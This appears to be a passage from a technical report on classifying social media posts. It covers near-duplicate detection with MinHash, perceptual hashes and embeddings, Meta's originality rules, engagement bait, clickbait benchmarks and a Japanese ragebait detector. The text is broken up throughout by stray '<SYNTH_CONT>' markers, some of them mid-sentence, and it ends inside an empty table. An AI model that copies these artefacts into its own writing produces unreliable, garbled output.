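Comparing every new post with every old one would take far too long. A shortcut called MinHash uses a hash function to turn each three-word sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each post. The chance that two posts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. A system can do this with 100 different hash functions, divide the results into 20 groups of five, and compare two posts in full only if all five numbers agree in at least one group. For two posts with similarity s, the chance of a full comparison is:

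1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

That chance is over 99.9% when the similarity is 0.8 but only 47% when it is 0.5, so this set-up would miss the gold ring more than half the time. Using 33 groups of three raises the chance at 0.5 to 99%, but 23% of pairs with a similarity of just 0.2 then also need a full comparison, up from under 1%.

Jaccard similarity also works badly when one post is much longer than the other. If someone pastes the ring story into a long post with 60 three-word sequences, the similarity is 9/60, or 0.15, even though the whole story is there. Dividing the shared sequences by the number in the shorter post gives 9/9, or 1. This finds copies inside longer posts, but it also flags every post in which a critic quotes another post in full before answering it.

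### Matching pictures, video and meaning

Resizing a picture changes the file, so an exact hash no longer matches. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like. One common version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down, and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 ones and zeros. Compressing a picture usually changes only a few of them, while two unrelated pictures tend to differ on about half. Adding a border, cropping or mirroring the picture can change many more, so a thorough system also stores hashes of altered versions.

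For video, a program can fingerprint a frame every second and look for runs of matching frames. Meta launched a matching tool of this general kind for creators in Facebook's *Content protection* (2025). According to Facebook's description, quoted by Social Media Today, the tool scans Facebook and Instagram for full and partial matches to a creator's reels (short videos). Storyboard18's *Meta rolls out new mobile tool to shield Facebook reels creators* explains that it uses the same system as Rights Manager, Meta's copyright tool, and shows the percentage match between two videos. A 95% match means the videos are very similar, not that there is a 95% chance the second uploader did something wrong.

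None of this catches a full paraphrase. "There was somebody's wedding band inside my sourdough this morning" shares no three-word sequence with the original ring story. An embedding model can help here by turning each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

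The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Similar meaning is much weaker evidence of copying than shared wording. Thousands of people announce every week that they have passed their driving test, and their posts have similar embeddings without any copying. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" may also have similar embeddings. Embeddings are good for finding possible copies, but a "copied" tag should require more evidence, such as several shared unusual details.

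### Judging what the reposter added

After the search finds an earlier post, a language model can compare the two. This order saves computation because the model reads only the pairs that the search has found.

Instagram's *Original Content Guidelines* require more of the reposter's own work if removing their contribution would leave the content virtually the same. This test would work well in a codebook. For text posts, ordinary code can isolate the contribution by deleting the passage that matches the original, then give the model both posts and the remaining text. A remainder such as "So true!!" adds nothing of substance, but "This story is from 2019 and the bakery says it never happened" makes the repost a correction, so a "copied" tag would be wrong.

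A model can also detect changes in meaning that barely affect similarity scores. Deleting the word "not" from the middle of a 100-word post leaves the Jaccard similarity at 0.95, but it may reverse what the author said. Misquoting someone is arguably worse than copying them, and a platform might want a separate tag for it.

Reaction videos are harder to classify. Under Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), a reaction video is original if the creator appears on screen and adds new information or analysis, but not if they only watch, make faces or narrate what is already visible. A classifier needs both the speech and the images to apply this rule, and labellers will probably disagree about comedians whose humour comes from their facial expressions.

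It is unclear how reliably models make such judgements. In the closest evidence discussed earlier, GPT-5.2 scored only 43% on Reddit rules against low-effort comments. A model may do better at comparing two posts, since that is a more definite task than spotting low effort in one, but a developer should test the model on a few hundred labelled pairs before relying on it.

### Platform rules and their stated effects

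Meta demoted pages that posted unoriginal videos between 2021 and 2023, and announced broader penalties in July 2025. Facebook's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) defines unoriginal content as the repeated reuse of another creator's work without credit. Accounts that keep reusing other people's videos, photos or text posts temporarily lose access to Facebook's payment programmes, and Facebook shows everything they post to fewer people. Facebook also reduces the reach of individual duplicate videos and was testing links from duplicates to the original. Search Engine Journal noted that the announcement came shortly after YouTube clarified its payment rules on "inauthentic" content.

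In March 2026, Meta added examples of edits that don't make a post original, including borders, captions and changes of speed. Instagram introduced similar rules for reels in 2024 and extended them to photos and carousels (posts with several images) on 30 April 2026. An account that mainly posts unoriginal material no longer appears in recommendations, although its followers still see its posts. The account becomes eligible again when most of its posts over a rolling 30-day period are original.

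Facebook's 2025 definition covers reuse without credit, while Instagram's guidelines list crediting the creator among the low-effort edits that are not enough to make a post original. Anyone writing a codebook for a "copied" tag has to choose between these two rules, because many fan pages credit every picture and add nothing else.

Sato, in *Instagram says it doesn’t want your tweet round ups*, asked Meta about "clippers", who are often paid to post short extracts from other people's streams. Thousands of accounts may post the same moment with slightly different text. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company considers a range of factors, not just whether similar content already exists on Instagram. Sato thought some clips might have just enough added text to qualify as original.

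Meta reports that views of original reels on Facebook, and time spent watching them, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Instagram says that 75% of its recommendations in the US now come from original posts. These figures are weak evidence that the rules work. Viewing of all reels may have grown over the same period, and Instagram gives no earlier percentage. Both figures also depend on Meta's own decisions about which posts are original, so they would rise if its system mistook more copies for originals.

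Meta also removed more than 20 million accounts impersonating large creators in 2025, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%. But most copied posts don't involve pretending to be someone else.

None of these announcements includes an error rate. Facebook and Instagram both let people appeal, and Instagram concedes in its guidelines that "we may not always get it right". Publishing the share of appeals that succeed would give some indication of the error rate, but checking a random sample of the posts that the system classed as unoriginal would measure it better.

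### Copies remade with AI

In October 2026, WIRED reported that Instagram accounts were using AI-generated women to perform comedians' jokes. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026) summarises the findings. WIRED identified eight comedians whose videos these accounts had copied. One account with 250,000 followers repeated a joke by Julia Jasunas word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". Jasunas reported the account for impersonation, but she told WIRED that Meta found no violation because the account was passing the joke off as its own and not pretending to be her.

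Another comedian, George Brett Olson, complained publicly about a near-identical copy of his routine. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, replied that banning AI content wasn't practical, but that Instagram wanted to send more traffic to original creators and that it would be good to work out what to do about AI creators "ripping off content wholesale". In a question-and-answer session that month, he said that Instagram doesn't reduce the reach of content just because AI made it, and admitted that its ranking sometimes makes mistakes (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*).

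Visual artists have the same problem. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, describes an Instagram account that made AI videos from the work of the artist Andrew Scott. One video passed 50 million views, and the account continued despite Scott's complaints.

A perceptual hash is likely to miss these copies because the picture is new. The jokes should be easier to find, because a program could transcribe each video and compare three-word sequences. A routine repeated word for word, including the "ums", would score close to 1. If the copier keeps the original sound, an audio fingerprint would work too. A remade painting has no words or sound to match. Image embeddings might find it, but they would also flag honest artists who paint in a similar style.

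Meta began to move in this direction on 17 November 2026, when it extended its content protection tool to Instagram. The main tool still looks for visual matches, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*, questioned how well it would detect AI versions set in a different scene. Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) reports that Meta will also look for AI videos that reuse a creator's audio, starting with a small group of creators. Meta is separately running a limited test to detect copied scripts, according to Schimkowitz (2026), in *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools*. Mosseri said of the launch, "We will not get everything right at first".

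When the tool finds a match, the creator can block it, add a label that links to the original, track its performance or leave it alone. Creators can also put partners on an allow list so the tool doesn't flag them. Leaving the decision to the creator avoids many wrong flags, since the creator usually knows who had permission. But the tool only protects creators who are eligible and enrol, and it could let someone block a parody or a critical review.

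### When a correct match leads to a wrong tag

Suppose a matching system reports 1,000 copies. Reviewers find that 980 do repeat an earlier post, but that the account had a good reason to repeat it in 250 of those cases. The system finds matching content with 98% precision, but a "copied" tag based on the match alone has a precision of only 73%. The numbers are invented to illustrate a gap that occurs in practice. Better matching would barely reduce it.

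Memes are an obvious source of such mistakes because they put new jokes on familiar pictures. The caption may cover so little of the image that a perceptual hash barely changes. A developer can reduce the problem by reading the text in the image and comparing it separately, so that only posts with the same picture and the same joke count as copies. Even then, nobody may know who made an old meme. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s algorithm clamps down on repurposed, unoriginal photos and posts* reports that Meta admitted its system struggles with common memes that are years old. Sato raises the related case of mood-board accounts, whose only original work is selecting the photos.

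Quotations and stock phrases cause similar trouble. Song lyrics, Bible verses and "Happy birthday to my beautiful daughter" all appear in huge numbers of posts. Ignoring very short matches helps, as does keeping a list of texts that have circulated too widely to be attributed to any one account. Newspapers also publish identical text legitimately, because hundreds of them pay news agencies for the right to print the same story. An allow list of publishers deals with most of those cases.

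Campaign templates are harder to separate from spam. If a charity asks supporters to paste a paragraph about a hospital closure, 400 people may post identical text in an afternoon, but 400 paid fake accounts may do the same. The text is the same in both cases, so a platform has to check whether the accounts are new, whether they post about anything else, and whether the charity published the template openly.

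Wrongly tagging a copied public warning can do more harm than the copying. A water company's notice telling people to boil their tap water should spread word for word, and demoting the copies would hide it from people who don't follow the company. But hoaxes also spread as urgent warnings that people copy and paste, so a warning should be exempt from the tag only when its text matches a notice from an official account.

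The worst mistake is to tag the author as the copier. A platform records when a post reached its servers, but not when someone created it. If a photographer puts a picture on her website on Monday, a meme page uploads it to Instagram on Tuesday, and she posts it there herself on Friday, the earliest version in Instagram's records is the meme page's. A delay in indexing could have the same result even if she had posted first. When Instagram announced its 2026 rules, radar.ph reported that creators in the Philippines feared their own posts would be flagged. The report doesn't establish how often such mistakes happen, and EMARKETER found it unclear how Instagram verifies the original source.

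Upload time should therefore be only one clue among several. A sharper or uncropped version of a picture is more likely to be the original, although AI tools can now sharpen and extend images convincingly. An account that has posted dozens of photographs from the same place is more likely to belong to the photographer than one that posts a different person's work every hour. If the clues conflict, the platform can link the two posts to each other without labelling either as the copy.

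## Engagement bait and clickbait

Engagement bait, unlike a copied post, is usually recognizable on its own because it asks for a like, a comment or a share. Clickbait is harder to judge. A headline may show that the writer has left something out, but confirming that it is misleading requires reading the linked article. Neither was among the fourteen categories that Meta dropped in July 2025.

### Five kinds of request

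Facebook gave examples of five types of engagement bait in a 2017 announcement, which the fact-checking site Snopes (2017) described. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* (Watti, Millner and colleagues, 2023) turned these types into definitions for labelling posts. The table follows those definitions, with invented examples.

| Type | What the post asks readers to do | Example |
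|---|---|---|
| Vote baiting | Vote with a reaction, comment or share | "Heart for tea, thumbs up for coffee!" |
| React baiting | React to the post | "Like this if you love your gran" |
| Share baiting | Share it with friends, often for a prize | "Share to win a hot tub" |
| Tag baiting | Name a friend | "Tag someone who's always late" |
| Comment baiting | Comment with a set word, number, phrase or emoji | "Type YES if you grew up in the 80s" |

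Explicit requests for engagement are among the easier things to tag because labellers can point to the words that make the request. Two raters separately sorted 791 posts into engagement bait, posts that asked questions instead, and posts that did neither, and their agreement was exceptionally high (kappa = 0.97). All the posts came from one Facebook page, so agreement would probably be lower on a mixed feed.

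Even a list of phrases can find many requests for engagement. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) searched 559,149 LinkedIn posts for wording such as "comment below", "repost" and "follow for more". They found requests to comment in 3.1% of posts, to share in 5.6% and to follow or connect in 2.4%. They excluded posts under 50 words, so these figures are weak evidence about the short posts typical of Facebook.

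A phrase list also makes obvious mistakes. One of the LinkedIn patterns was "share this", which would match "I'm delighted to share this news". Another was "let me know in the comments", which people often write when they sincerely want an answer. A language model can usually tell these uses from bait, so a developer could use the list, which takes little compute, as the first stage of a cascade and have a model check the matches. The list would still miss "c0mment" and any request that appears only in a picture.

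People have a good reason to keep asking for comments. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that posts got about 60% more comments when the author asked for them, after allowing for length, links and other features. The requests may not have caused the difference, since authors may save them for their best posts.

### Requests that nobody spells out

Meta's guideline covers only posts that "explicitly request engagement", but a post can attract reactions without asking for any. Someone can publish a photo of a cake with the caption "I bet nobody will notice that my gran turned 100 today", or a sum with a wrong answer that thousands of people will want to correct. To tag these posts, a classifier has to guess why someone wrote them, and it could wrongly flag a sincere post about a gran who really did turn 100.

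A tag that covered implied requests, such as closing questions, would flag many more posts. In the LinkedIn data, 9.7% of posts ended with a question, about three times the share that explicitly asked for comments. Some of these questions are the familiar "Agree?", but others come from people who want to know the answer. Posts ending with a question got slightly fewer comments than the same author's other posts, so a closing question alone is poor evidence of successful bait.

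### The smoking-cessation page

Watti and colleagues studied three years of posts from a Hungarian Facebook page they help run, which supports people trying to quit smoking. The period began on the day in June 2018 when Facebook extended its engagement-bait rule to Hungarian. They excluded advertised posts, posts without images and posts that weren't about quitting, which left 791.

The raters judged that 75 of the 791 posts (9.5%) met Facebook's definition of engagement bait. About two thirds of these used comment baiting. Another 341 posts encouraged a response by asking a question, such as whether the reader knew anyone who could draw strength from the post. A tag that also covered those questions would have caught 416 posts, or 53% of the page's posts.

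These figures show what the rule would catch if Facebook applied it perfectly. The researchers couldn't see which posts Facebook had actually flagged, so they looked for signs of demotion in the number of people each post reached. Posts with engagement bait reached an average of 810 of the page's followers, compared with 978 for posts with neither bait nor questions. Watti and colleagues conclude that Facebook was demoting the bait. That is plausible, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and total reach did not differ significantly. The feed's ranking also depends on many other things, so the bait posts may have reached fewer followers because they were less interesting.

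The researchers also found that people hid or reported the bait posts about as often as the other posts, which they saw as a challenge to Facebook's claim that users dislike bait. This is weak evidence because people rarely hid or reported any post. At roughly 0.12 hides or reports per 1,000 people reached, the 75 bait posts together would have drawn about a dozen.

Most of the 75 flags would have been correct under Facebook's rule. Silverman and Huang exempted posts that ask for help or advice, but a support page mostly offers help and advice. It is much less clear that the posts deserved a penalty, because commenting may be part of the treatment for someone who has just quit smoking.

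### Legitimate requests

Most false positives for engagement bait will probably be posts that do ask for a reaction and have a good reason for it. Health support groups are one example. Others are:

- **Missing-person notices.** Each share might reach a witness, so a request to share is the whole point of the post. These notices often keep circulating after the person is found, but an outdated notice needs a correction, and an engagement-bait tag would not supply one.
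- **Polls.** An allotment society might write "Heart for Saturday, thumbs up for Sunday" to choose a date for clearing the paths. This fits the definition of vote baiting exactly. Meta's exemption for posts that ask whether people support an issue doesn't clearly cover it, so the codebook should say that a poll is acceptable if somebody will use the result.
- **Emergency information.** Meta exempts requests to share urgent information about natural disasters and life-threatening events.
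- **Charity appeals.** Meta exempts these too, which gives scammers a reason to imitate them.

*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 205,000 posts from 11,400 accounts and identified about 18,700 as scams. Of these, 4,597 were engagement bait, while only 163 exploited people's emotions with fake charity campaigns and similar appeals. Exempting charity appeals would therefore have let through few of the scam posts in this sample. The fake appeals may do more harm per post than ordinary bait, but a platform should remove them as fraud, since calling them "engagement bait" would understate the problem.

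Innocent posts that closely resemble the category are called hard negatives. A classifier with an overall false positive rate of 1% could still tag a third of all appeals for missing children. A random sample of 1,000 posts might contain two missing-person notices or none, so the developer has to collect hard negatives deliberately and calculate a separate false positive rate for each kind.

### The curiosity gap and the article behind the headline

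Clickbait often creates a curiosity gap by telling readers that something interesting has happened but leaving out the detail they need to understand it. The headline "This much-loved Leeds bakery has closed its doors for good" omits the bakery's name, so readers have to click to learn it, whereas "Harper's Bakery in Leeds closes after 90 years" includes it. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) lists the curiosity gap as one of ten clickbait tactics. The others include exaggeration, unfinished stories, lists and superlatives, direct appeals to the reader, and emotional triggers, which overlap with ragebait.

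Every headline leaves something out, so people disagree about how much is too much. For *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) had five people label each of 2,907 headlines from Croatian news sites. The labellers' agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, far below the 0.97 for explicit requests on the smoking page. The majority called 53% of the headlines clickbait, so clickbait may be common on news sites, unlike in a feed of friends' posts.

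The Croatian labellers saw only the headlines, because that is often all readers see. This is a reasonable way to label curiosity gaps, but not to judge whether a headline is misleading. A labeller who sees only "New tax will hit pensioners" can't tell whether the article describes a tax on most pensioners, which would make the headline fair, or only on those with incomes above £100,000.

Researchers have treated detecting mismatches between headlines and articles as a separate task. *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* (2026) describes earlier systems that measured the similarity between the two texts, or learned which parts of a long article to compare with its short title. As with copied posts, a headline and an article can use similar words but have opposite meanings.

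A language model can instead read the article and check whether it supports each claim in the headline. This takes much more computation than reading the headline alone, since an 800-word article is over 1,000 tokens and a headline is perhaps 15. The article may also be behind a paywall, or the publisher may change it after the model has read it. A platform could reserve this check for headlines that are spreading widely or that a classifier that needs less computation flags as doubtful.

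### What "Click It or Leave It" measured

In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) combined a language model's embeddings with simple measurements of style. Their data came from two public collections of news headlines and the Clickbait Challenge 2017, a set of 38,830 Twitter posts from US news outlets. Five crowd workers rated each Twitter post on a four-point scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a median of at least 0.5 as clickbait. From the combined data they selected 20,000 clickbait headlines and 20,000 others, and kept a tenth for the final test.

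An OpenAI embedding model turned each headline into 1,000 numbers. The researchers added 15 "informativeness measures", such as how often the headline used "you", superlatives, numbers or exclamation marks, and how easy it was to read. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on both sets of numbers. It reached 92% precision, 90% recall and an F1 of 0.91. F1 was 0.86 with the embeddings alone and 0.82 with the 15 measures alone.

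The style measures are easy to inspect, which also makes their weaknesses visible. One of them is a "baitness" score that averages four components, including this one for how eye-catching a headline is:

eye-catching = (bait punctuation marks + 3 × share of capital letters + numbers) / 3, with a maximum of 1

The invented headline "Flood warning: 3 dead, 12 missing" contains two numbers and one capital among 33 characters, so it scores 0.70. "This actress has finally revealed her secret" scores 0.02. On this component, a sober news report looks far more like clickbait than obvious bait does. The full model uses much more information, but Anđelić and colleagues found that language models make similar mistakes. The models wrongly flagged factual headlines with numbers, quotation marks or dramatic words, including one about five American soldiers killed in Iraq. They also missed calmly worded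 clickbait that left out crucial context.

In *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026), the same team put the detector into a browser extension that shows a coloured badge next to headlines. The extension also uses GPT-4o-mini to write a "spoiler", one or two sentences that give away what the article says. In testing, the detector wrongly flagged 150 of 2,007 headlines that weren't clickbait (7.5%) and missed 208 of 1,993 that were. At these error rates, more than 90% of flags would be correct on a news site where half the headlines are clickbait, but only 39% would be correct on a feed where 5% of posts are clickbait.

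### Synthetic clickbait in "An Interpretable Benchmark"

Nofar and colleagues created clickbait by having GPT-4o rewrite ordinary news headlines using one or more of the ten tactics, so they knew which tactics each headline contained. They then compared prompted models with BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) on this data. BERT's F1 was 0.91. GPT-4o reached 0.40 without examples in the prompt and 0.43 with them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached at most 0.47.

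This huge gap is probably due more to the test than to the models. BERT was trained on headlines that GPT-4o had rewritten, so it could learn GPT-4o's style as well as the tactics. In both of the published examples, the original headline capitalises only the first word and names, while the rewritten one capitalises nearly every word. If that pattern holds throughout the data, a case-sensitive classifier could do well using capitalisation alone.

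The published scores also don't fit a single test set. BERT's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of its test headlines were clickbait, but the prompted models' figures imply only 11% to 16%. F1 tends to be lower when the category is rarer. If GPT-4o had kept the same error rates on a test set like BERT's, its F1 when prompted with examples would have been about 0.64, still below BERT's but much closer to it.

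### Do prompted models still trail trained ones?

In 2023, researchers tested GPT-3.5 on English and Chinese clickbait datasets. According to Nofar and colleagues, prompting gave reasonable accuracy and adding examples helped, but GPT-3.5 still did worse than models trained for the task. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) still describes the field this way.

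Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, tested GPT-4o and several trained models on three English datasets. They also built a system in which GPT-4o writes one argument for a headline's credibility and one against it, and a smaller trained model takes the headline and both arguments as input. Their results were mixed, and the table lists them alongside those of the other studies.

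| Test | Models trained for the task | Prompted models, best results |
|---|---|---|
| Michaluk and colleagues, F1 | 0.91 (embeddings and style measures), 0.84 (ready-made RoBERTa) | 0.84 (Gemini-3 Flash), 0.82 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Anđelić and colleagues, F1 | 0.78 (BERTić, trained on South Slavic languages) | 0.73 (Mistral 7B), 0.68 (GPT-4.1) |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on three datasets | 94%, 88%, 74% (own system); 88%, 83%, 60% (BERT) | 89%, 86%, 66% (GPT-4o) |

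The 2023 finding still holds for the best specialised systems, but a prompted model can now match or beat an ordinary fine-tuned one in English. The Croatian results are worse than they look, because labelling every headline as clickbait would have scored about 0.71 if F1 there refers to the clickbait category, as the figures suggest. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so the remaining gap may be smaller or gone.

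Part of the trained models' advantage may also come from learning the habits of the people who labelled the data. Prompts can convey those habits too, sometimes better through examples than through a definition. Adding a definition of clickbait to the basic English prompt reduced GPT-4.1's F1 on the Croatian headlines from 0.60 to 0.43, while adding examples instead raised it to 0.68. Perhaps the definition was stricter than the labellers were. The prompt in *Click It or Leave It* had a different problem, because it defined clickbait partly as "misleading" titles but told the model to judge the title alone.

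### Four tagged posts

These posts are invented. The tags follow the codebook entry for engagement bait given earlier and the account of clickbait above.

| Post | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Comment LEMON if your mum is your best friend. Let's see who really means it!" | Engagement bait | The post asks for a fixed word that has no use except as a comment. |
| "Missing since Tuesday: Rafal, 14, last seen at Otley bus station in a green coat. Please share, and ring 101 if you've seen him." | None | It explicitly asks for shares, but it concerns a missing person and tells readers what to do with information. |
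| "Doctors are begging over-50s to stop eating this breakfast food." The linked article quotes one dietitian who recommends less sugary cereal. | Clickbait | The headline hides the name of the food. The article also shows that "doctors are begging" is false. |
| "Day 3 is often the hardest. Type a number from 1 to 10 to tell us how bad your cravings are." A stop-smoking group posted this. | Unclear | The post asks for a number, which fits the definition of comment baiting, but the answers could help the group support its members. |

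Labellers could reasonably disagree about the stop-smoking post. One might say that asking for a number is a quick way to collect comments, and that a group wanting to help would ask what people are finding difficult. Another might reply that someone struggling with cravings can manage to type "9" when they can't face writing a paragraph. It would help to know whether anyone from the group answers the people who type 9, but there are no replies to check when the post first appears, so the classifier should leave it untagged.

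## Ragebait and emotionally manipulative posts

Ragebait is harder to tag than engagement bait because its definition depends on the author's purpose. "Comment YES" is a request for comments whatever the author intended, but an infuriating post is ragebait only if its author meant to anger people and gain from their reactions. The same words can therefore be ragebait when one person posts them and not when another does.

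### Expressed, caused and exploited emotion

A post can express an emotion, cause one in its readers, or use their emotion to get something from them. The examples are invented.

| What the post does | Example |
|---|---|
| Expresses anger | "I'm furious. They cancelled the last train again and I missed my daughter's concert." |
| Causes anger | "The inspectors found that staff had left residents without water overnight." |
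| Exploits anger | "People who bring dogs into cafés are selfish and everyone secretly hates them. Prove me wrong." |

The inspection post contains no angry words but would anger many readers. A classifier that looks for emotional language would miss it and flag the post about the train. Researchers have for years labelled the emotion a writer expresses separately from the emotion the text evokes in readers. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) describes one example, EmoBank, a collection of 10,000 English sentences labelled this way.

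Exploitation is different because the evidence for it may not be in the post. The café post looks like bait, but someone who can't stand dogs in cafés could have written it sincerely.

Readers are not very good at working out what an author felt, let alone why the author posted. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people, who labelled the emotion they had expressed in each of their own posts. Other people then guessed the emotion in 1,440 of the posts. Their guesses had an average F1 of 0.47 against the original labels (0.44 for anger) and 0.57 against each other (0.52 for anger). Labellers can therefore agree with one another about an author's state of mind and still be wrong. A prompted model, Qwen3-VL, did about as well as the readers, with an average F1 of 0.49 against the original labels.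 The people who wrote these posts were trying to show their feelings, and a motive that someone wants to hide is presumably harder to guess.

Angry replies don't prove that a post's author wanted them. According to *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024), replies to misleading posts contained more moral outrage once the platform displayed a fact-check written by users, even though each post's author had the same intention as before.

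Some systems handle these questions separately. *PropaInsight* (2024) prompts a model to identify a news article's main intent, the persuasion tactics it uses, and the feeling or belief that each passage is meant to produce. The output is easier to check because a person can accept the tactic and reject the intent, but the model's account of the intent is still a guess.

Using several models doesn't guarantee a correct label, because they can all misread a text in the same way. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had four models vote on whether a text manipulates readers through fear, anger, hope, anxiety or sadness, because no existing dataset had all the labels it needed. The more the models disagreed, the closer the system moved the label to 0.5, which is a sensible way to record doubt. The system's macro-F1 of 0.85 is for detecting disinformation, so it doesn't show how often the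 emotion labels were right.

### A ragebait detector for Japanese posts

The most direct evidence on tagging ragebait comes from Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*. They define ragebait as content that someone deliberately designed to provoke anger or outrage, with the aim of gaining attention and engagement. They built their detector in five steps:

1. They took a 1% sample of Japanese-language activity on X from October 2022 to June 2023. Removing very short posts, promotions and posts with little engagement left 5.8 million.
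2. GPT-5.4 mini labelled a random 20,000 of these and classed 822 (4.11%) as ragebait.
3. Because 822 examples were too few, the researchers trained a rough classifier on them and used it to find 30,000 popular posts that were likely to be ragebait. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 8,747 of these.
4. After removing duplicates, they had 9,279 ragebait posts. They added the same number of other posts, for a total of 18,558.
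5. They trained six small Japanese language models on most of this set and combined the best three by majority vote.

Two crowdworkers checked 200 of the labels without seeing the model's answers. Each agreed with GPT-5.4 mini about 75% of the time (kappa 0.50), almost as often as they agreed with each other (78.5%, kappa 0.57). Their disagreement on more than a fifth of the posts suggests that the category itself is hard to judge consistently.

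On 2,000 test posts, half of them ragebait, the combined classifier had a precision of 82.65% and a recall of 86.20%. But GPT-5.4 mini had also labelled the test posts, so these figures measure how well the classifier reproduces that model's labels. If the classifier's disagreements with GPT-5.4 mini were unrelated to that model's disagreements with people, the classifier would agree with a person on only about 67% of such posts. The true figure may be higher, since classifiers sometimes outscore the models that labelled their training data.

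Qi and colleagues then ran the classifier on 17.4 million posts, and it flagged 6.42% of them, or about 1.1 million. But the test scores imply that it wrongly flagged 181 of the 1,000 innocent test posts, and at that rate it would have flagged at least 18% of the larger collection. The rates probably differ because about half of the innocent test posts came from step 3 and were hard negatives, which the rough classifier had already wrongly flagged. Ordinary posts are easier to classify, so the test scores can't give the classifier's precision on an ordinary feed.

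### Topics and replies

The flagged posts were mostly about subjects that people argue over. Qi and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the posts into 25 topics. Four of these (party politics, interpersonal conflict and moral condemnation, vaccines and infectious diseases, and gender and discrimination) made up 52% of the content of flagged posts, compared with 15% of the content of other posts. Words such as "vaccine", "discrimination" and "LDP", Japan's long-dominant political party, were typical of flagged posts, while words like "cute", "photo" and "happy" were more common in the others.

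People who want to provoke others probably choose subjects like vaccines and political parties, but a classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the subjects themselves as signs of ragebait. The hard negatives in the training set should have reduced this risk, since many were probably about politics too. A developer could measure the remaining risk by collecting a few hundred calm posts about vaccines or elections and counting how many the classifier flags.

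Reactions to flagged posts were also angrier, as measured by other models that detected emotions in replies and in quote posts, where someone shares a post with their own comment.

| | Flagged as ragebait | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with anger | 27% | 4% |
| Quote posts with anger | 36% | 6% |
| Negative replies | 52% | 21% |
| Negative quote posts | 63% | 23% |

Flagged posts gained replies and quotes faster than other posts by authors with similar follower counts. They gained reposts slightly faster and likes at about the same rate.

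The flagged posts attracted more anger than the unflagged ones, which Qi and colleagues regard as evidence that the classifier detects what they defined. This supports part of their definition, but the comparison doesn't hold the topic constant, and a factual post about a tax rise may get angry replies as well. It also doesn't separate people whom the post provoked from people who shared the author's anger. Nearly half of the replies to flagged posts were positive, so some probably came from supporters. Comparing flagged and unflagged posts on the same topic would be a better test.

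### One example against the definition

The paper includes translations of three posts that GPT-5.4 mini and both crowdworkers agreed were ragebait. In one, the writer complains that there are almost no good or kind people in the world, that everyone is pretending, and that many people are "nothing but filth and scum".

This post clearly expresses disgust and might upset some readers, but there is no sign that the author wrote it to gain engagement. It doesn't name anyone, single out a group, ask a question or issue a challenge, and nobody in particular has a reason to answer it. The author could easily be someone who has had a terrible week. The account might post such things every day to start arguments, but nothing in the text shows that.

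All three labels are understandable given the instructions. The crowdworkers had to consider whether the author seemed to want to anger, upset or provoke readers, and whether the post upset them or would upset others. The model's prompt included similar criteria. Neither the crowdworkers nor the model was asked whether the author was seeking engagement, so the labels cover a broader category than the definition.

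Another example fits the definition better. Its author claims that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing, and adds, "I wonder why." The post targets people who are likely to object and invites them to do so, but its author may simply believe the claim. A tag like "likely to upset people" would describe the detector's output more accurately than "ragebait", without accusing the author of trying to provoke anger.

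### Persuasion techniques and the datasets that contain them

Instead of guessing why someone wrote a post, a classifier can look for particular techniques in its wording. This approach comes from research on propaganda, which *Prta* (2020) defines as trying to influence someone's opinion on purpose. That definition includes intent, but the techniques are easier to see in the text. The organisers of a 2019 contest chose 18 that people could judge without looking anything up, according to *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019). Three are especially relevant to emotional posts, and again the examples are invented:

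- **Loaded language** uses words with strong emotional associations: "Our spineless council has caved in again."
- **Appeal to fear** builds support for an idea by making people afraid of the alternative: "Build the bypass or bury your children."
- **False dilemma**, also called the black-and-white fallacy, presents two options as if there were no others: "Either you back the curfew or you're on the side of the vandals."

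Researchers test models on a few shared datasets. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) used the articles from the SemEval-2020 Task 11 contest. Three other papers from 2026 introduced new collections: *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues), *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues), and *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar).

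| Dataset | Texts | Techniques | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
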